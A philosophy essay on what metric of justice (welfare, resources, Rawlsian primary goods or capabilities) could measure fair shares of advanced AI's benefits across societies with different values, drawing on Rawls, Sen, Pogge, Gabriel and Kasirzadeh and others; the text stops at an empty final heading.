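# Measuring fair shares of the benefits of advanced AI across societies with different values

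## Why sharing AI's gains requires a common measure

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to spread the technology's economic and social gains across countries. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and much of the world may see little of the wealth those systems produce. Proposed remedies include cash payments, free use of AI models, and grants of compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems.

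Judging whether any such scheme is fair requires a way to tell whether one society's share is larger than another's. Political philosophers call the measure they use to compare people's shares the metric of justice, or sometimes the currency of justice. Income is the most familiar candidate. People choosing a metric for a single country can draw on its public political culture, meaning its shared institutions and the ideas about fair cooperation that people use to interpret them. The world has little, if any, shared culture of this kind, and societies disagree about how much growth, schooling, liberty or family life is worth. It is an open question whether one list of goods can serve for all of them.

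### Three separate questions

Discussions of a fair share of AI's benefits tend to conflate three questions: whether people everywhere have a claim to a share, if so what rule should divide the benefits, and what the shares consist of when we compare them. Philosophers call the rule a distributive principle, and the usual options are equality, priority to the worst off, and a guaranteed minimum for everyone. The third question is about the metric, which is whatever the rule divides. Anderson (2010), in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, treats the metric and the rule as the two things any theory of distributive justice must specify.

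Govind Persad's chapter *Justice and Public Health* shows that the questions are separate, using a chart of life expectancy in South America. Life expectancy is above 80 years in Chile and below 70 in Bolivia and Guyana. A planner who wants to maximise total years of life would add five years to the lives of Chileans rather than four years to the lives of an equal number of Bolivians. A planner who gives strict priority to the worst off would choose the Bolivians. The planners disagree about the principle, but both measure benefits in years of life and assume that Chileans and Bolivians have claims on the same budget.

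Persad notes that any principle can be combined with any metric, and that the choice of metric matters more in some cases than in others. Clean water probably improves people's lives on every measure in common use, but a tax on alcohol looks worse if the planner counts drinkers' pleasure than if the planner counts only what people own or are able to do. AI is likely to have uses of both kinds. Planners could perhaps ignore the metric if they shared only uses that resemble clean water, but they cannot ignore it when they hand out general-purpose models or compute, because the recipients will use them for very different ends.

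### The case that everyone has a claim

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026), by two researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest recent answer to who has a claim. It defends a "Central Claim" about advanced technologies: "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use." The paper defines advanced technologies as those that change many aspects of life and can be expected to create enormous value. If AI turned out to do neither, the claim might not apply to it. The claim covers people who contributed nothing directly to the technology. It therefore includes, by the figures the paper cites, the one person in ten who lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day and the two billion people who have no Internet access.

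They offer five arguments:

- Human rights: where people need a technology to obtain adequate food, health or schooling, their right to those goods gives them a claim to the technology.
- Beneficence: anyone who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost ought to do it, and developers who can spread a powerful technology widely are often in that position.
- Circumstances of birth: it is unfair that birthplace decides so much of a person's prospects, and technology is a strong means of evening them out.
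- The global "tree of knowledge": inventors draw on centuries of other people's discoveries, and on a worldwide network of labour, data and public institutions, so they owe something in return.
- Global economic institutions: the rules of the world economy bind everyone and leave many people in hardship, so those who control powerful technologies should use the gains to offset that injustice.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not think that each argument is enough on its own to establish the whole conclusion. Human rights support claims only until basic needs are met. The tree-of-knowledge argument is harder to apply to young children and remote islanders, who may have contributed little. Their main reply is that nobody could work out each person's contribution, so the best practical course is to benefit everyone. They also accept that inventors may deserve more than others, but they reject an inventor's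 claim to exclusive benefit.

The word "materially" is important here. On their account, a person benefits materially only through goods or services they can actually enjoy, as opposed to "a theoretical opportunity contingent upon additional factors." Being free to use a technology, with permission and without interference, is not enough. A free AI tutor on the web is only a theoretical opportunity for a child whose village has no electricity. Philosophers draw a similar distinction. In *Capabilities versus Resources*, Kelleher (2013) contrasts an effective ability to reach a goal with a merely formal one, which a person has as long as no law forbids the attempt.

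Under this standard, a country cannot fulfil its duty by publishing a model and counting all eight billion people in the world as beneficiaries. But many kinds of benefit still count. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept direct use of the technology, services that reach people through a state or another intermediary, and money from redistributing the financial returns. They describe the Central Claim as largely "mechanism agnostic".

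Gabriel and Kasirzadeh come closest to the question of the metric when they discuss circumstances of birth. If the wrong to be put right is that people's life chances are so unequal, a critic may ask why anyone should have a claim to benefit from technology in particular, and whether it would be better to transfer the wealth that technology creates. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this uncertainty about the currency of global egalitarian justice, and they give three replies. First, decisions about advanced technology have unusually large consequences, as access to steam power and electricity had for earlier generations. Second, spreading the benefits of technology is likely to work, because the way a technology enters social and economic institutions shapes people's later opportunities. Third, large transfers of money, whatever their merits, are not happening, so the responsibility may pass to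 those who can act.

This seems persuasive as a defence of using technology to make outcomes fairer, but it does less to settle what we should measure. All three parts of the reply concern how to bring about fairness, and we cannot tell whether an outcome has become fairer until we know what to look at in people's lives. Their list of considerations that decide how much people are owed has the same gap. Two of these are the size of the benefit that the technology can unlock and the seriousness of people's underlying situation, and we cannot assess either without a measure of benefit.

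The five arguments also suggest different measures. The human rights argument rests on basic needs and capabilities, and the argument from beneficence is about happiness and flourishing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh illustrate the unfairness of birth with child mortality and secondary schooling. The tree-of-knowledge argument is about a return on contributions, which is easiest to measure in money, while the argument from economic institutions covers wealth, rights and opportunities. People who hold these views can all agree that everyone should get something, but they may disagree once a fund has to decide what to send and to whom.

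### What shares could be measured in

Four candidates dominate the philosophical literature:

- Welfare is how well a person's life goes, usually in terms of pleasure or satisfied preferences.
- Resources are goods external to the person, such as income, wealth, job opportunities and legal rights.
- Primary goods are the political philosopher John Rawls's list of the all-purpose means that citizens need whatever their aims, from basic liberties to income and the social bases of self-respect.
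- Capabilities are what a person is really able to do or be, as distinct from the means that the person holds.

Primary goods are one version of the resource view, but influential enough to need their own name. As Pogge notes in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, the word "currency" can mislead because it suggests a single uniform thing, like money. Welfare might be like that, but rights, resources and capabilities come in bundles, and anyone who compares two bundles has to say something about how more of one good makes up for less of another. An index is a rule that combines the amounts into one ranking or number. Some theorists do without a complete index and accept that some pairs of bundles will have no ranking.

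### What a usable metric must do

A philosophically attractive metric can still be useless for running a scheme. To be usable, it has to support comparisons between people and let them check the shares in public. The people it covers also have to be able to accept the reasons for it.

The demand for public checking comes from Rawls and his followers. As Robeyns (2011) explains in *The Capability Approach*, they want everyone to be able to easily obtain and verify the information behind a complaint of injustice. Anderson argues that only an objective metric can satisfy this demand, which counts against using happiness or satisfied preferences as the measure. Robeyns reports that the philosopher Richard Arneson rejects the demand, arguing that if justice requires measures that can't be publicly checked, we should accept the loss of publicity. Arneson may be right about what justice is, but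 his reply helps much less with an agreement between governments that do not trust each other, since a government that cannot check what it or others received has little reason to keep to the terms.

The comparisons a metric must support depend on the principle of fairness being applied. Pogge distinguishes three cases for principles that govern a society's institutions. A principle of equality requires comparisons among people who live under the same institutions. Priority to the worst off also requires comparisons between the institutions a society has and those it could have. A guaranteed minimum that applies to several societies requires comparisons across them, to check whether each has reached the same minimum. Global benefit sharing is harder because the people sharing the gains live in different societies, so even equality requires comparisons across borders.

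Welfare is hard to use as a common measure because, as Robeyns notes, some people adapt to deprivation and others get used to affluence. A fund that sent help wherever people reported the least satisfaction could pass over those who had learned to expect very little.

Differences in values most directly threaten the demand for acceptable reasons. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this demand to AI within one society. He argues that where AI systems help decide who gets credit, welfare payments or parole, citizens must be able to accept the principles behind them despite their different moral beliefs, and that a company's private goals are not an adequate justification. He borrows from the philosopher Jonathan Quong the idea that citizens can refer to "some common point of view". It is much less clear that such a point of view exists across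 societies. Pogge (1999), in *Human flourishing and universal justice*, thinks that a universal criterion should be modest and abstract so that people with different ideas of a good life can share it. This is sensible advice, but the less a criterion includes, the more disputes it is likely to leave undecided.

### Two societies and one package

Imagine two societies, Ferra and Scola, with the same population and the same starting point. People in Ferra want industrial growth more than almost anything else, while people in Scola care more about schooling and time with relatives. An international fund offers each society an identical AI package of compute, free use of the same models, tutoring software and money to train engineers, and announces that the shares are equal.

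The two shares are equal in the sense that the bundles match item for item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains why this sense is unsatisfactory, using the example of people who each receive the same number of apples and oranges. Those who prefer apples will want to swap with those who prefer oranges, and both sides gain from the swap, so insisting on identical bundles leaves almost everyone worse off than they could be. Ferra might likewise trade some tutoring software for some of Scola's compute. Once the bundles differ, the fund needs another way to tell whether the shares are equal. It could use market prices, but the price of compute depends on what buyers around the world will pay, which may have little to do with how much an extra hour of it helps a family in Scola.

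So the fund might look at results. Suppose an auditor can score each society's gains out of ten after five years. Ferra has gained 8 points in industry and 1 in schooling and family time, while Scola has gained 2 and 9. Their totals then depend on how much weight each category gets.

| Weights | Ferra's gain | Scola's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ferra's own (80% industry, 20% schooling and family time) | 6.6 | 3.4 |
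| Scola's own (20% industry, 80% schooling and family time) | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Even (50% each) | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Each society has done better than the other by its own weights. Robeyns describes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test", under which people have a justified complaint if they would trade their whole situation for someone else's. Neither society would trade, so it may seem that the fund has no complaint to address.

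But suppose it has one more allotment of compute, which under its rules must go to whichever society is worse off. Scola is worse off by Ferra's weights, and Ferra is worse off by Scola's. By the even weights, Ferra is worse off by a single point, so it would get the compute. The even weights are less neutral than they look, because they too depend on a judgment about how much industry is worth relative to schooling and family life, and neither society shares that judgment.

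## Rawls's case for primary goods and why he did not apply it worldwide

Rawls compares the means that people hold rather than what they achieve with them, so he doesn't have to decide how much industry is worth relative to family life. Two citizens with the same rights, opportunities and income have equal shares by this measure, even if one builds a company and the other spends most of the day in prayer. But Rawls designed the measure for the citizens of a single democratic country, and he chose not to extend it when he wrote about relations between countries.

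### The list and its purpose

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defends two principles for a society's "basic structure", meaning its main political and economic institutions and how they fit together. The first gives every citizen the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions, and only if the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged (the "difference principle"). Rawls argues for both principles with a thought experiment, the "original position", in which representatives choose rules on behalf of citizens. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing any citizen's social position, talents, religion or aims.

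The representatives have to do their best for people whose aims they do not know. Rawls solves this by giving them the list of primary goods. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), a lecture that he later expanded, he attaches a reason to each of the five items:

- Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience. People need these to develop a sense of justice and to form and revise their own view of a good life.
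- The freedom to move around and to choose one's own work, with a good variety of openings to choose from. This lets people pursue different ends and change their minds.
- The powers of offices and positions of responsibility, which give scope to people's capacities for self-government.
- Income and wealth, which help people to reach a wide range of ends because they can exchange them for other things.
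- The social bases of self-respect. These are features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth.

Rawls added self-respect to the list after a colleague, David Diamond, objected that Rawls's drafts on equality ignored status. Rawls counts only its social bases, such as the publicly known fact that citizens have equal rights, and not how anyone feels. An auditor can check whether the law gives women the same rights as men, but would struggle to check how much each woman respects herself. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls calls primary goods "workable" because anyone can observe a citizen's share and compare it with another's. The economist Amartya Sen objects that people with equal shares may still be able to do very different things with them, which the next section discusses.

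### How the priority of liberty shortens the index

Combining five kinds of goods into one index looks no easier than combining Ferra's factories with Scola's schools. Rawls avoids most of the work by ranking some goods ahead of others. The basic liberties always outweigh the public good. For example, a government may not deny a group the vote to stop its members from blocking policies that promote growth. It may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, even if the people who would lose the liberty would also gain from greater efficiency. So the index doesn't need an exchange rate between liberty of conscience and income.

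Fair equality of opportunity also ranks ahead of the difference principle. In a society that satisfies both prior requirements, everyone has the same liberties and fair opportunities, which leaves mostly income, wealth and positions of authority to compare. In the simplest version of the theory, the least advantaged are the income class with the lowest lifetime expectations. An index of income and wealth alone needs hardly any weights. The later formal proofs about indexes apply to whatever goods still have to be weighed.

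This shortcut works much less well for comparing countries. Rawls requires that liberty take priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", which depend on a society's culture, its experience of running institutions and its level of economic development (which need not be especially high). The shortcut also assumes that everyone has the same liberties. Suppose a fund compares a country that has high incomes but bans minority religions with a poorer country that lets everyone worship freely. Because their liberties differ, the fund cannot leave liberty out of the comparison. It could weigh liberty against income, which Rawls hoped to avoid. It could instead always put liberty first, but then it would count a comfortable autocracy as worse off than a destitute democracy and send its help to the autocracy.

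Rawls also accepts that the ranking will not persuade everyone. If someone insists that every human interest can be traded against every other at some rate, he writes, the two sides have reached an impasse. He suggests continuing the discussion by showing that the scheme of liberties fits the most essential convictions of a democratic regime. This may persuade a sceptical democrat, but someone who does not share those convictions has less reason to accept it.

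### Two grounds for the same list

Rawls changed his mind about why these goods belong on the list. In 1971 he argued, roughly, that any rational person wants them, whatever else that person wants. Course notes from Pomona College describe them as goods that people need to carry out any rational plan. In the preface to *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls traces the notion to a criticism by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which convinced him that the representatives behind the veil needed some theory of what is good for people. The 1971 argument relies on a claim about planning in general, so it should apply to a herder in Mongolia as much as to a lawyer in Boston.

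But some religious orders regard wealth as a hindrance, and a believer who thinks that salvation depends on keeping the faith may not see the freedom to abandon it as an advantage. A defender of primary goods can reply that nobody has to use goods they do not want. This is a good answer to a monk who turns down extra income, but a weaker one to a community, because its members have to live with the effects of their neighbours' wealth and liberties whether or not they use their own.

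The claim that rational people want primary goods also fails to explain why Rawls ranks liberty above income, since people who want both may disagree about which matters more. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that Rawls had not sufficiently explained why liberty should come first, and Rawls agreed. He then argued that the priority rests on a conception of the person "that would be recognized as liberal", and not on rational interests alone.

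Rawls's *Social unity and primary goods* (1982) applies the same idea to the list as a whole. He writes that primary goods depend on a certain conception of the person, and that emphasising this removes "a serious ambiguity" in his book. Economists in the utilitarian tradition worry about comparing people's welfare because nobody can see into another person's mind. Rawls thinks the difficulties in his theory are moral and practical, since we first have to decide in what capacity to compare people.

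Rawls answers that we compare people as free and equal citizens. These citizens have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. Primary goods are what people need to develop and use these powers and to pursue their particular aims, so the fact that many people crave a good does not qualify it for the list.

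To draw up his list of primary goods, Rawls starts from the idea of fair cooperation among citizens. He hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs accept the same principles for their own reasons. He does not derive the list from ends that people have in common, because he doubts that a comprehensive study of history would find many and thinks that any it did find might not suit a conception of justice. He also declines to average what the religions and philosophies in a society would each require.

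By the time of *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls was explicit that he drew the idea of free and equal citizens from the public political culture of a constitutional democracy. He thought people learn to see themselves as free and equal by living under institutions that treat them that way, and that most would never arrive at the idea through private reflection.

Rawls's change of argument leaves anyone who wants a worldwide list of primary goods with a dilemma. The earlier argument, that every rational person wants these goods, would apply in any country, but it is disputed and does little to rank the goods. The later argument, that free and equal citizens need them, gives a firmer reason for including each good and for putting liberty first, but only to people who already accept that they and their neighbours are such citizens. Other societies could still adopt the list, but the later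 argument gives them no reason to do so.

One could extend Rawls's argument worldwide by saying that all human beings, whatever their culture, have the two moral powers and therefore need the same goods. This seems plausible, and many philosophers believe something like it. But Rawls wanted to build on ideas that citizens already share so that he would not have to rely on a general moral doctrine that some of them reject, and this approach gives up that advantage.

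### Peoples instead of persons

*The Law of Peoples* is Rawls's main work on justice between societies. In it he uses the original position a second time, now with representatives of whole "peoples", meaning organised societies that can act on moral principles as well as self-interest. Behind the veil of ignorance, the representatives do not know how large, strong or economically developed their own society is.

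Liberal peoples, which are constitutional democracies, and "decent" peoples take part. Decent peoples are not liberal, but they respect human rights, do not attack their neighbours and give their members a real say in politics through consultation. Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. Macedo (2004) explains in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another* that a decent people may still keep women or religious minorities out of the highest offices. Rawls leaves out aggressive "outlaw" states, societies too burdened by bad conditions to run decent institutions, and benevolent regimes that give their members no meaningful role in political decisions.

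The representatives agree on eight principles, including independence, keeping treaties, non-intervention and respect for human rights. The eighth is a duty to assist peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent regime. The difference principle is not among the eight. We should expect this if the list of primary goods rests on the citizenship ground, because Kazanistan does not regard all its members as free and equal citizens. Rawls wants to require of decent peoples only what they can accept as equals of all other peoples.

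The duty of assistance is to help a society become able to manage its own affairs under just or decent institutions. The duty ends once the society can do so, even if it is still relatively poor. Rawls believes that such institutions do not require great wealth and that political culture matters far more than natural resources. He contrasts Japan, which prospered with few resources, with Argentina, which struggled with many. Macedo is reluctant to rely heavily on this view, and cites the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who attributes the persistent poverty of sub-Saharan Africa and the Andes to geography, including disease and distance from navigable water. If Sachs is right, outside help could achieve more than Rawls expects, but the duty could still have a cut-off.

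Under this duty, an AI fund would help countries that lack something they need to run decent institutions. It might pay for AI systems that help a failing health ministry or tax office. Once a country could run such institutions itself, it would have no further claim, however rich the leading AI countries became. Rawls makes an exception for inequalities that damage fair relations among peoples. A country whose negotiators faced a rival with vastly better AI might have a complaint under this exception, but the complaint would be about unfair bargaining, and a fund could address it without making the two countries equally rich.

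Rawls still uses primary goods for some comparisons between countries. He suggests estimating the wealth of two countries "in primary goods", and he uses the same measure to mark the point at which a people has met its basic needs. So he seems to accept that such comparisons are possible, but he denies that a gap between two countries above that point gives the poorer one a claim on the richer one. He says less about why the measure should be acceptable in a place like Kazanistan. For basic needs, something close to the argument from rational wants may be enough, since few people dispute that they need food, security and some income.

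### A country that declines AI

Rawls's main argument against a worldwide difference principle uses two imagined cases. In the first, two liberal or decent countries start with equal wealth and populations. One saves more and industrialises, while the other prefers a pastoral, leisurely life. Decades later, the industrial country is twice as wealthy. Under an egalitarian principle with no cut-off, it would have to pay taxes to the pastoral country for as long as the gap lasted. Rawls finds this unacceptable because both peoples were free to make their own decisions and responsible for them. In the second case, both countries secure equal justice for women, but one keeps a high birth rate because of religious and social values that its women freely hold. It ends up with half the wealth of the other, and Rawls again rejects a tax.

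The same reasoning applies to a society that turns AI down. Suppose Ferra and Scola are equally rich, and both have reliable electricity, skilled engineers and a real offer of the best models. Ferra automates its factories and offices. Scola votes to keep AI out of its classrooms and most of its workplaces, because its people want humans to do the teaching and caring. Twenty years later, Ferra is twice as rich. On Rawls's view, Scola has no claim on Ferra's gains. This seems right, at least in this case, since the people of Scola got what they voted for and it would be odd if they could also collect the profits from automation they turned down.

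Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, points out that Rawls's argument relies on the difference between inequality that people choose and inequality that comes from their circumstances. Most countries without much AI lack the money, the power supply or the chips for it and have not declined it, so the pastoral case has little bearing on them.

Even a real refusal may differ from Rawls's example. His pastoral country keeps the wealth it had, but Scola might lose some of its wealth if Ferra's AI drives down the world price of the accounting and translation services that Scola exports. The extra wealth in Rawls's example also comes from the industrial country's own saving. If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right that inventors draw on a worldwide stock of knowledge and data, some of Ferra's gain comes from a stock that Scola helped build. In that case, Scola could decline to use AI and still have a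 claim to part of the returns.

People born after the vote make the case harder still. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, argues that Rawls's international theory makes a society's present members bear all the costs of their predecessors' choices, while his domestic theory does not treat children this way. In Rawls's just society, children have the same basic liberties and fair opportunities as everyone else, however irresponsible their parents were. They may bear other costs of their parents' decisions only if this raises the position of the worst off, mainly by giving parents a reason to behave responsibly.

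Pogge agrees that a self-governing society should bear more than an equal share of the consequences of its decisions, but he asks why it should bear all of them, especially when the people who lost out had no say or when luck played a large part. His position seems better than either unlimited transfers or none. It raises the problem of measurement again, because sharing part of a loss through a fund requires measuring the loss. Leisure is not among Rawls's five goods, so an index of income and wealth would record Scola's slower life purely as a loss.

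### Whether the world has a basic structure

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued long before *The Law of Peoples* that Rawls should have applied his principles to the whole world. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz proposed two principles. The first is that redistribution should give each society a fair chance to build just institutions and meet its members' basic needs, because some countries have ample resources and others do not. This principle would apply even if countries never traded. The second is a global difference principle, which Beitz thought appropriate because countries do trade and depend on one another.

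The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains how Beitz and Pogge use Rawls's own reasoning to argue against him. Rawls focuses on the basic structure because it allocates the advantages of cooperation and sets the rules for how people deal with one another. Beitz and Pogge reply that international institutions do the same. Beitz concludes that the veil of ignorance should also hide people's nationality. In 1989 Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race, gender or social class.

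The philosopher Brian Barry doubted that trade creates this kind of relationship. He noted that the Beaker Folk of prehistoric Europe exchanged pottery, ornaments and weapons with other groups, but that we would hardly consider them and their trading partners a single cooperative enterprise. Other critics, including Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel, argue that principles like Rawls's exist to justify a state's coercive power over its own members.

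Barry's example of the Beaker Folk does not seem a close match for the modern economy, which has patent treaties, international lenders and export controls on chips. A poor country today faces rules that it did little to write and cannot easily escape, and those rules affect whether it can train or even run an AI system. Still, it may be possible to accept all this without accepting a worldwide list of primary goods. Beitz was working from the 1971 book, which based the list on what any rational person would want, and that argument extends easily to everyone. If the list is based on what free and equal citizens need, a shared economy is not enough to extend it worldwide, because trade does not give people a reason to regard one another as such citizens.

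Pogge's charge of inconsistency avoids some of this difficulty. Only the interests of individuals count in Rawls's domestic theory, but they do not count at all when the representatives of peoples choose the rules between societies. These representatives want their society to be independent, equal to others and stable, and they care how poor individual people are only as far as those aims require. Yet both liberal and decent societies say they care about the good of their members. Pogge argues that if the representatives gave even a little weight to people's interest in their economic position, they would prefer global rules that moderate inequality.

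This argument relies only on a concern that Kazanistan already has, so it does not require Kazanistan to adopt a liberal view of citizenship. It could support a shorter list of interests that liberal and decent societies both recognise, but it would not show how to weigh those interests against one another.

Tan objects instead to the idea that a duty of assistance makes a principle of justice redundant. A duty of assistance requires people to give away some of their wealth without questioning whether it should be theirs, whereas a principle of justice determines who should own it in the first place. A company that gives poor countries free use of its models as aid can attach conditions, but it is in a much weaker position to do so if those countries have a just claim to the same service.

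### The defence from public culture

Leif Wenar's *The Legitimacy of Peoples* (2002) defends Rawls's choice in a way that fits well with basing primary goods on citizenship. Wenar argues that Rawls draws his principles from ideas already in the public culture of the institutions he wants to regulate. In a democracy, those ideas are about citizens. The global public culture, found in treaties, international law and bodies such as the United Nations, is mostly about how peoples should treat each other. It has no developed idea of individuals as fellow citizens of the world who owe one another fair shares. On this view, principles for international institutions therefore have to address peoples.

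This has some merit as a description, since Rawls's principles for peoples look much like twentieth-century international law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Human rights are an obvious counterexample, because they belong to individuals and appear among Rawls's own eight principles. But Wenar could reply that human rights mostly set a minimum. They protect a person from starvation or slavery, without implying that a nurse in Peru and a nurse in Norway should have comparable prospects. If that is correct, global public culture includes a standard for the minimum each individual must have, but not for how individuals' shares should compare above it. A list of goods for a guaranteed minimum would then have better support than a list for a global difference principle.

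It is less clear that the defence justifies the present arrangement. Governments wrote most of the treaties, and the richest governments had the least reason to include global fair shares. Someone born in a burdened society might reasonably ask why the lack of a shared idea should reduce what others owe her. Public cultures also change, and Rawls expects peoples to care more about each other as they cooperate over time. If people in many countries came to depend on the same AI systems and argued about the rules in the same forums, they might come to believe they have claims on one another. Wenar explains why Rawls's argument for primary goods does not extend across borders, but other arguments might still support applying them worldwide.

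Macedo, who acknowledges Wenar's influence, thinks diversity alone is a poor reason to accept weaker standards of justice abroad, because disagreement alone would then decide what is just. He prefers to defend Rawls by appealing to the moral value of collective self-government. On the choice of metric, he says we can assume that citizens within the United States generally want more income, wealth and other primary goods, but not that whole societies do, since they may prefer to spend their efforts on culture or learning. France may have less income than the United States because it has made different choices about work, leisure and social services, but that does not make it worse off overall.

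This is a good objection to ranking countries by wealth, but a weaker one to comparing individuals. Macedo accepts a general assumption about Americans even though plenty of them do not want to maximise their income. A poor family in Scola may also want more money even though most of its neighbours voted for slower growth. Rawls considers two internally just societies, where the worst-off people in one are poorer than the worst-off in the other. He says that the Law of Peoples is indifferent between making and not making a transfer that would help the poorer group while leaving both societies just. Many readers will find this hard to accept, and the value of self-government does not obviously require it.

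### A list for peoples

Hoitink (2013), in *Global Justice as Fairness*, tries to combine the two sides with an account of "global primary goods". Hoitink agrees with Beitz and Pogge that principles of justice should apply to a global basic structure, but follows Rawls in having the representatives speak for peoples and not for persons. In *The Law of Peoples*, the representatives know whether their people is liberal or decent. Hoitink's thicker veil of ignorance hides each people's view of domestic justice, so the representatives can rely only on interests that any people has. Hoitink derives these interests from a people's ability to act as a political group and from a global counterpart of citizenship. Global primary goods are the goods that serve them.

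The representatives then choose two principles. The first establishes human rights that secure the minimum conditions a people needs to keep acting as a political group. The second requires a global political and economic order that minimizes the domination of peoples. Hoitink takes the idea of domination from the republican tradition in philosophy, in which a people is free when nobody else has arbitrary power over it.

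| | Whose shares count | Why a good is on the list | What the principles aim at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls, within a democracy | Citizens | Free and equal citizens need it | Equal liberties, fair opportunity and the greatest benefit to the least advantaged |
| Hoitink, between societies | Peoples | Peoples need it to act as political groups | Secure group agency and as little domination as possible |

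This would change what an AI fund looks for. A country with cheap access to excellent models would still be exposed to domination if a foreign supplier could shut down its hospitals and tax system by ending a contract. A small amount of computing capacity that the country controls might do more for its freedom than a larger amount that it rents. Counting users or measuring income would not show this difference.

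Hoitink's approach does not require decent peoples to accept a liberal idea of the citizen, which is an advantage over applying Rawls's list worldwide, but it is much less informative about individuals. A government could hold a full share of global primary goods while children in its villages gain nothing from AI that they can use. On Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's account, those children would still have an unmet claim to benefit materially.

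### Rawls and AI within one society

Gabriel keeps Rawls's list of primary goods and applies it to AI inside a single society. He argues that the basic structure consists of "sociotechnical systems", in which people and technology together produce stable ways of doing things. Gabriel thinks that Rawls's two reasons for regulating an institution by principles of justice now both apply to many AI systems. These systems deeply affect people's life chances, and they influence whether many separate choices add up, over time, to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. For example, an algorithm that labels someone a credit risk and raises the price of their loan makes them more likely to default.

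All of Rawls's principles then apply. Gabriel suggests that the list of basic liberties might need to include a right to privacy, since Rawls allows the list to vary with a society's technology. Under the difference principle, an AI system should do as much for the worst off as any alternative design could, not just improve on the current situation. Gabriel adds that taxing the winners afterwards may not make up for a bad design, because a payment cannot easily restore the social standing that people lost because of the system.

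Rawls's argument starts from institutions that people already share as citizens. If a welfare office in Nairobi uses a model that a company trained in California, the model becomes part of Kenya's basic structure, and Kenyans can demand that it serve the worst-off people in Kenya. They may also ask why the worst-off person in Kenya should have so much less than the worst-off person in California. The answer depends on whether the model helps to create a basic structure that Kenyans and Californians share, as Beitz might argue, or whether they still relate to each other only as members of different peoples, as Wenar argues.

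## The capability objection and the dispute over a universal list

Rawls counts two people's shares as equal when they hold the same goods, even if one of them can do more with those goods. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, argued that this is the wrong comparison even within one country, and proposed comparing people's capabilities instead. His proposal looks promising for comparisons across cultures, because people who want very different goods may still want some of the same abilities.

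### Why Sen rejected goods as the measure

In his lecture, Sen argues by elimination. He imagines dividing a sum of money between two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much pleasure as the other from any given income. For example, suppose there are 100 units of income and each person's pleasure rises with the square root of their income.

- A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of pleasure, gives the disabled person 20 units and the other person 80, because the other person turns money into pleasure more efficiently.
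- Someone who wants the two to have equal pleasure does the reverse, and gives the disabled person 80.
- Someone who applies Rawls's difference principle looks only at income here, and gives each person 50.

Sen thinks that utilitarianism makes the disabled person doubly worse off and that the even split gives him too little. Equal pleasure looks better, but it gives us no reason to help him if his temperament is so sunny that he is as happy as anyone else, even though he still cannot get around town. Sen concludes that the disabled person's claim to help must rest on what he is unable to do. He calls the abilities at stake "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community.

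Rawls set such cases aside because he worried that pity for people distant from us would distort our judgment. Sen replies that the problem goes well beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size. He accuses Rawls of "fetishism", by which he means treating goods as if they were advantage itself, when advantage is a relation between goods and a person.

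Sen does not want capabilities to settle every question of justice, though. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) points out that women tend to live longer than men who receive the same care. A planner who aimed only to equalize people's ability to live long would therefore give men more care, which Sen thinks would be unfair to women. He would replace primary goods with capabilities in the difference principle but keep separate rules for liberty and fair procedure. An AI fund that measured capabilities would presumably need such rules too.

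### An equal AI allowance

Suppose a fund gives every adult 40 requests a day to a good AI model, and unused requests lapse at midnight. A clerk lives in a city with steady electricity, reads and sees well, and speaks a language the model handles well, so she can get 1,200 useful answers in a 30-day month.

A farmer in another country has the same allowance, but because of power cuts she can charge her phone on only 15 days of the month. She never learned to read and is nearly blind, so her daughter types the questions and reads out the answers. Her daughter has time for ten questions a day. The model handles the farmer's language so badly that half of its answers are useless. The farmer gets 75 useful answers a month, and the clerk can get 16 times as many.

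| Change to the farmer's situation | Useful answers a month |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Twice the allowance | 75 |
| Reading lessons alone | 75 |
| Electricity every day | 150 |
| A model that handles her language well | 150 |
| A spoken interface, so that she no longer depends on her daughter | 300 |
| Electricity, a better model and a spoken interface together | 1,200 |

The farmer and the clerk differ in what philosophers call conversion factors, the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine how much a person can do with a given good. Giving the farmer more of the good does nothing for her. The factors also interact. Reading lessons or eye surgery alone would be useless, because she needs to be able both to see the screen and to read. A fund that counted only requests would report perfect equality and have no reason to pay for a battery.

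Sen cares about capabilities, and even useful answers are only a step towards them. An answer about a sick goat helps the farmer only if she can buy the medicine. A capability is an opportunity that a person is free not to take, so the clerk may ignore her allowance completely without having a smaller share. Sen gives the example of Gandhi, who went as hungry during his fasts as a famine victim but could have eaten.

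Someone who prefers to measure resources could object that the two women never received the same good. A model that fails half the time in the farmer's language is a worse model, and power cuts and missing schools are shortages of resources too. I think the objection is right about much of the example, but it is harder to apply to her eyesight, and Pogge's defence of resources depends heavily on how we treat such differences.

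### The linen shirt

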